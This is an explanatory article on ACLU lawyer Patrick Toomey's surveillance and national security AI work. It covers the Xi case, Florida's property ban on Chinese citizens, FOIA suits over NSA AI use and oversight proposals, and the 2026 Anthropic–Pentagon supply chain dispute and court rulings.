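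A Senate report later found that the Commerce Department security unit behind her investigation had become a "rogue, unaccountable police force" that broadly targeted offices with many Asian American employees. The ACLU joined her suit in 2021. She settled the next year for $550,000 and an annuity worth $1.25 million over ten years, according to the ACLU's *In Historic Settlement, U.S. Government to Pay Wrongly Prosecuted Chinese American Scientist*. The Senate's findings probably helped her case a lot, and Xi has no comparable findings about the FBI.

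### Florida, New York and the border

Toomey has also worked on cases about measures that put whole groups under suspicion. In *Shen v. Simpson*, he helped represent four Chinese citizens living in Florida and a property broker in their challenge to a 2023 state law. With narrow exceptions, the law bars people from buying property in the state if their permanent home, or "domicile", is in China and they are not US citizens or permanent residents. People with non-tourist visas or asylum may buy one home on up to two acres, but not within five miles of a military installation. Florida has more than 20 such installations, many near city centres, according to the ACLU's *Shen v. Simpson*.

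The plaintiffs argued that the law was discriminatory and vague, and that it conflicted with the federal system for reviewing foreign purchases on security grounds. A trial judge refused to block the law in 2023. In February 2024 an appeals panel blocked it for two of the plaintiffs, because they seemed likely to win their argument that it conflicted with federal law.

A different panel ended that protection by a two-to-one vote in November 2025. In *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, Judge Luck (2025) held that none of the plaintiffs had standing to challenge the purchase ban. Three of them intended to stay in Florida indefinitely, so they were domiciled there and the ban didn't apply to them. The fourth, a student, was arguably domiciled in China, but she hadn't shown that she planned a purchase the law would forbid.

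Luck accepted that concerns about "National, individual, land and food security" had motivated the law, according to NextShark's *US appeals court OKs Florida's ban on Chinese citizens buying property*. He did not decide whether they justified the purchase ban. The panel ruled that the plaintiffs were unlikely to defeat two other requirements. One makes people domiciled in China register property they own, and the other makes all buyers swear that they are complying with the law. Judge Charles Wilson dissented, arguing that regulating foreign investment is a federal matter.

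The plaintiffs dropped the case on 30 December 2025. Three of them had won a federal ruling that they could buy homes, though Florida's courts don't have to read the law the same way. The issue matters beyond Florida because at least 29 states restrict foreign ownership in some way, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law*.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists Toomey as a lawyer for the plaintiffs in two New York cases. In *Raza v. City of New York*, Muslim residents and organisations accused the police of spying on them because of their religion. The city defended the surveillance as counterterrorism work and settled in 2017 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on that justification. *CLEAR v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, which ran from 2019 to 2023, was a FOIA suit for records about counterterrorism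 teams that question travellers at the border. The suit could decide only what the agency had to disclose, not whether the questioning was lawful.

### What a mistaken suspicion costs

When the ACLU joined Xi's case, Toomey called it a "glaring example of an innocent American's privacy rights being grossly violated" and said the government should stop spying on Americans without a warrant. But requiring a warrant might not have protected Xi, because the surveillance court had approved some of the monitoring, presumably based on the same false allegations, as Toomey and Gorski suggested. A judge who hears only from the government has little chance of catching an agent's false account of the evidence.

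Toomey's argument is stronger on who is exposed to mistakes like this. Xi's work required him to write to colleagues in China, so the FBI had many ordinary emails it could misread. An American physicist who collaborated only with people in the United States would have been in much less danger.

The criminal case lasted less than four months, but the US Attorney's Office announced the charges in a press release and the story spread widely. Temple put Xi on leave and suspended him as interim chair of the physics department. He lost access to his laboratory and graduate students, lost his role as principal investigator on research projects, and had to pay substantial legal fees. In 2023 Toomey said that Xi and his family had "been through hell these past eight years". Some of this damage came from the university and the press, which acted on the FBI's accusation before anyone had tested it in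 court.

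## From surveillance to national security AI

An FBI agent treated Xiaoxing Xi's emails as evidence of a crime. Security agencies increasingly want AI to help make such judgments about who deserves suspicion. Since 2021, Toomey has been trying to find out how they use AI and to persuade the government to set rules for it.

### The 2021 records request

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study AI's effects on national security, published its final report of about 750 pages. The commissioners wanted intelligence agencies to use AI at every stage of their work by 2025, including surveillance and the prediction of threats. Later that month the ACLU filed a FOIA request asking several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, the NSA and the CIA, which AI tools they were using, what rules applied to those tools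 and what dangers the tools posed.

"The problem with these AI systems is that they're black boxes," Toomey told Axios. He was complaining mainly about secrecy, which a records request can help reduce. Engineers often use the phrase differently, for a system whose workings even its makers can't explain.

The commission's chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued that the United States had to compete with China. The commissioners also recommended civil rights assessments, independent testing and ways for people to seek redress. In a post about the request, Toomey welcomed these ideas and accepted that AI might speed up some tasks and help analysts. But he objected that the commissioners called for "immediate" deployment without insisting that the safeguards be in place at the same time.

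Nearly three years later, Toomey told the Senate that the public knew "next to nothing" about the AI these agencies had deployed, which suggests that the request had revealed little by then.

### Two sets of rules

Toomey made that complaint on 6 December 2023, as one of 21 participants in a Senate forum on AI and national security. Faiza Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, also took part. They reported in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* that most of the technology executives and former officials at the forum wanted agencies to adopt AI rapidly.

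President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that October. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then drafted rules that would require federal agencies to list their riskier AI uses publicly, assess a system's likely effects before using it, and reduce the dangers they found. But the draft exempted intelligence agencies and "national security systems", a legal category of government information systems that a separate policy would cover later.

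Toomey objected to this two-tier system in his written statement, arguing that the exemption covered some of the uses most likely to hurt people. He wanted security agencies to follow the ordinary rules by default and depart from them only for specific uses, with a public justification and strong oversight.

Toomey gave the senators four main examples:

- **Screening travellers.** Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System combines secret rules with biographical and other data to judge whether someone is a threat. A bad result can mean a long detention at the border, an intrusive search or an unexplained visa denial. Toomey said there was no public evidence that the system was reliable, and that it might draw on terrorism watchlists made up disproportionately of Muslims.
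- **Scoring social media.** Homeland Security had bought tools that claim to measure the "sentiment" of posts, find "derogatory" information about people and give them risk scores. Some of these tools covered US citizens.
- **NSA analysis.** The NSA has used AI "for a very long time", in its own words. Toomey said it might be using AI to choose new targets, process intercepted calls and analyse the messages it collects, including Americans' messages.
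- **Facial recognition.** An intelligence research program called Janus aimed to recognise millions of people from partial views, at distances of more than half a mile. The ACLU had learned this from a 2019 presentation it obtained in a FOIA lawsuit.

His evidence was strongest on social media, because the government's own reviews had found little sign that the monitoring worked. It was weaker on facial recognition, where the false arrests he cited came from ordinary policing. On the NSA, he had to write that agencies "may" be doing things, and he relied partly on the commission's description of what was possible. The Automated Targeting System's secret rules may not be AI as most people now use the term, but a bad rule can still make a traveller miss a flight.

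### The proposals with Faiza Patel

In 2024, while the Biden administration was writing the separate policy for national security systems, Toomey and Patel published two sets of proposals. The first, *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* in Just Security, covered what agencies should disclose.

Toomey and Patel began with the definition of a national security system, which was so broad that it might cover anything from military targeting to immigration enforcement. The FBI and Homeland Security do both security work and ordinary law enforcement, so either could escape the OMB rules by labeling a system as national security. Toomey and Patel wanted a narrow definition with public examples. They also wanted each agency to explain why a system qualified, and OMB, the Defense Department or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to check.

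Agencies would also have to keep inventories of these systems, listing each one's purpose and actual uses, training data, inputs and outputs, how staff work with it, and the risks to people's rights. Existing disclosures often omit such details. For example, the FBI used AI to process and score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment of that system didn't mention AI.

Two other proposals came directly from surveillance reform. Toomey and Patel wanted agencies to review classified AI inventories, impact assessments, policies and legal memos for release, as the USA Freedom Act already requires for the surveillance court's significant opinions. If a document would make no sense with the classified parts blacked out, the agency would publish an unclassified summary. They also wanted annual reports on national security AI, including statistics on how many people in the United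 States it affected. They modeled the statistics on the yearly report that gives the number of Section 702 targets.

Toomey and Patel accepted that agencies would have to keep some operational details secret. The surveillance court's opinions show that agencies can publish a good deal about a classified program without ruining it, but those opinions mostly explain rules. Toomey and Patel wanted the annual reports to cover error rates, thresholds and data inputs as well, and knowing what score triggers a search would help a smuggler. A government could reasonably publish how often a system is wrong and keep the threshold secret.

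Their second article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* in Just Security, dealt with who would oversee the government's use of AI in national security. Their model was PCLOB, which Congress created in 2007. After the 2013 Snowden leaks, PCLOB published informative reports on the phone records program and Section 702. Its members can see classified files and question officials, which outside lawyers like Toomey can't do.

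PCLOB was also small, with a 2023 budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. The government spent about $175 billion in 2018 on counterterrorism, the work PCLOB oversaw, or roughly $100,000 for every $7 in PCLOB's 2023 budget. The inspector general of Homeland Security alone had a budget of $214.9 million. Of PCLOB's board members, only the chair worked full time, and the board had often lacked enough members to operate. It had published just eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups.

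Toomey and Patel suggested that Congress either expand PCLOB or create a new body with full-time members, more technical staff and access to training data, tests and models. The new overseer would cover all national security AI. PCLOB's mandate was limited to counterterrorism, which could exclude counterintelligence programs aimed at Chinese Americans, and therefore cases like Xi's.

The overseer could only recommend that an agency stop using a system, and the agency could ignore the advice. But Toomey had spent years on *Wikimedia v. NSA* without getting any judge to rule on whether Upstream was lawful, so a body that could at least examine the systems would have been an improvement.

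### ACLU v. NSA

While making these proposals, Toomey also sought records about the NSA's use of AI. On 7 March 2024 the ACLU sent FOIA requests to the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department's inspector general.

The most important document was a joint evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in intercepting communications, which the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department finished in October 2022. Toomey had asked for its release in his Senate statement. The ACLU also wanted any assessments since 2022 of the risks to privacy and civil rights, and the NSA's plans and studies from 2023 onwards, including a 60-day study of generative AI that the agency's director had mentioned publicly.

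The NSA refused to speed up the request and rejected an appeal. The inspector general's office put the request in the fast queue but warned that it might miss the deadline. On 25 April the ACLU sued in federal court in New York, and Toomey signed the complaint with Beth Haroules of the New York Civil Liberties Union. According to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the evaluation had found basic gaps in how the NSA tracks its AI capabilities. If so, the NSA, like the public, lacked a full list of the agency's AI systems.

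The ACLU (2024) lists the case as ongoing on a page it last updated in May 2024. *Parties* (2025), published by Mealey's in June, covers two lawsuits over AI at the NSA and the Defense Department, one of which is apparently this case. The parties had told the courts that they were negotiating over the requests or that agencies had begun handing over records.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's page for its *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) now links to a copy in the office's FOIA reading room. The office had added the link by 14 December 2025, so it probably released the copy in the twenty months after the ACLU sued. The page still describes the evaluation as classified, which suggests that the public copy is redacted.

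The lawsuit may well have caused the release, since this was the first document the ACLU had asked for and the suit targeted the inspector general's office. But the office gives no reason for posting it, and agencies also post records that other people have requested.

### What became of the proposals

The ACLU sued months before Biden's policy for national security systems came out. Toomey told FedScoop, in *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*, that he hoped the policy would include the transparency principles that the administration and even the intelligence agencies had endorsed.

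Biden issued the policy in October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25. An accompanying framework banned certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The framework came closer than the blanket exemption to what Toomey had asked the Senate for. It also required agencies to keep inventories of high-impact uses, but it didn't create the independent overseer that he and Patel wanted.

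PCLOB itself lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member. An overseer built on the same model would have had the same weakness, because more staff and money don't help much if a president can remove the board's members.

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11, which directs agencies to change their policies and contracts so they can adopt AI faster. The new memorandum requires agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy law but has no framework for doing so, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC, which campaigns for stricter rules, also objected that NSPM-11 mentions the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although many noncitizens have those rights too.

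Agencies have good reason to move quickly in some of this work. The NSA uses AI to look for intruders in computer networks, and an analyst trying to stop an attack can't wait weeks for an impact assessment. Urgency is a much weaker reason to skip the assessment for software that scores travellers, because Homeland Security could test that software before using it, and it can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Toomey's proposal for exceptions tied to specific uses would have allowed for this difference.

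### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, involved Toomey's concerns about both surveillance and AI. Anthropic sold Claude for national security work, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

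Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. On 16 March the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Toomey is one of four ACLU lawyers listed on the brief, which his colleague Ashley Gorski signed. In the ACLU's announcement, Toomey called Anthropic's advocacy "laudable" and protected by the First Amendment, and said Congress also had to protect people from mass spying.

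The brief, attached to the ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), explained why a promise to use AI lawfully might not protect much. Agencies buy Americans' data from commercial brokers, who collect it from phone apps and other sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, had admitted buying location data from phones in the United States, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Even when the records have no names attached, a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday usually belongs to one identifiable person. AI can match thousands of phones to their owners this way much faster than analysts can.

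In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. Defence and intelligence officials have argued that this ruling doesn't cover data anyone can buy, and no federal statute clearly forbids the government from buying it. If the officials are right, the Pentagon could use Claude to track Americans with purchased data without breaking an "any lawful use" contract.

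The ACLU and CDT supported this argument with the history of surveillance law. They accused the government of stretching the meaning of words such as "relevant" in Section 215 and "targeted" in Section 702, then fighting to keep courts from ruling on cases like *Wikimedia*. They warned that the same could happen with AI.

That history is a good reason not to rely on the word "lawful", but Anthropic was an awkward ally. In a footnote, the ACLU and CDT acknowledged reports that the company hadn't objected to agencies using its AI on information collected under FISA, possibly including Section 702. If those reports are right, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance may have allowed agencies to use its AI on messages from programs that Toomey had spent years fighting.

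The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief for the government. It argued that officials who answer to the Constitution should make decisions about war, and that a company that sells to the military can't keep a veto over how the military uses its product (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). This is a serious argument, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives and a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation.

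The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws against the company. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) reported that the ACLU and other groups also filed a brief there in June. Lin ruled for Anthropic in August and set aside one of the designations. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

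The other designation was made under a broader 2018 law, and only the D.C. Circuit could review it. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinions in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers any risk that someone, even someone with good intentions, will manipulate a product so that it doesn't work as needed. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon needs new versions.

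Katsas agreed with a central point of the ACLU and CDT brief, that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech. His agreement didn't help the company, because he concluded that the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not the advocacy. The two are hard to separate, since Anthropic was publicly defending the same limits it wanted in the contract.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions does neither. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Henderson's reading seems better suited to the problem, since the Pentagon could have protected its operations by buying from someone else. But Katsas's answer was that contractors also used Claude, and checking each of their uses would have been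 slow and uncertain.

If Anthropic won, Americans would still depend on one company's contract terms, which Anthropic could change and competitors could decline to adopt. Toomey's appeal to Congress addresses that problem better than the lawsuit can. The ACLU supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill that would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The bill would bind the Pentagon whichever AI it used and leave the decision with elected officials, as the America First Policy Institute says it wants.

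On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.
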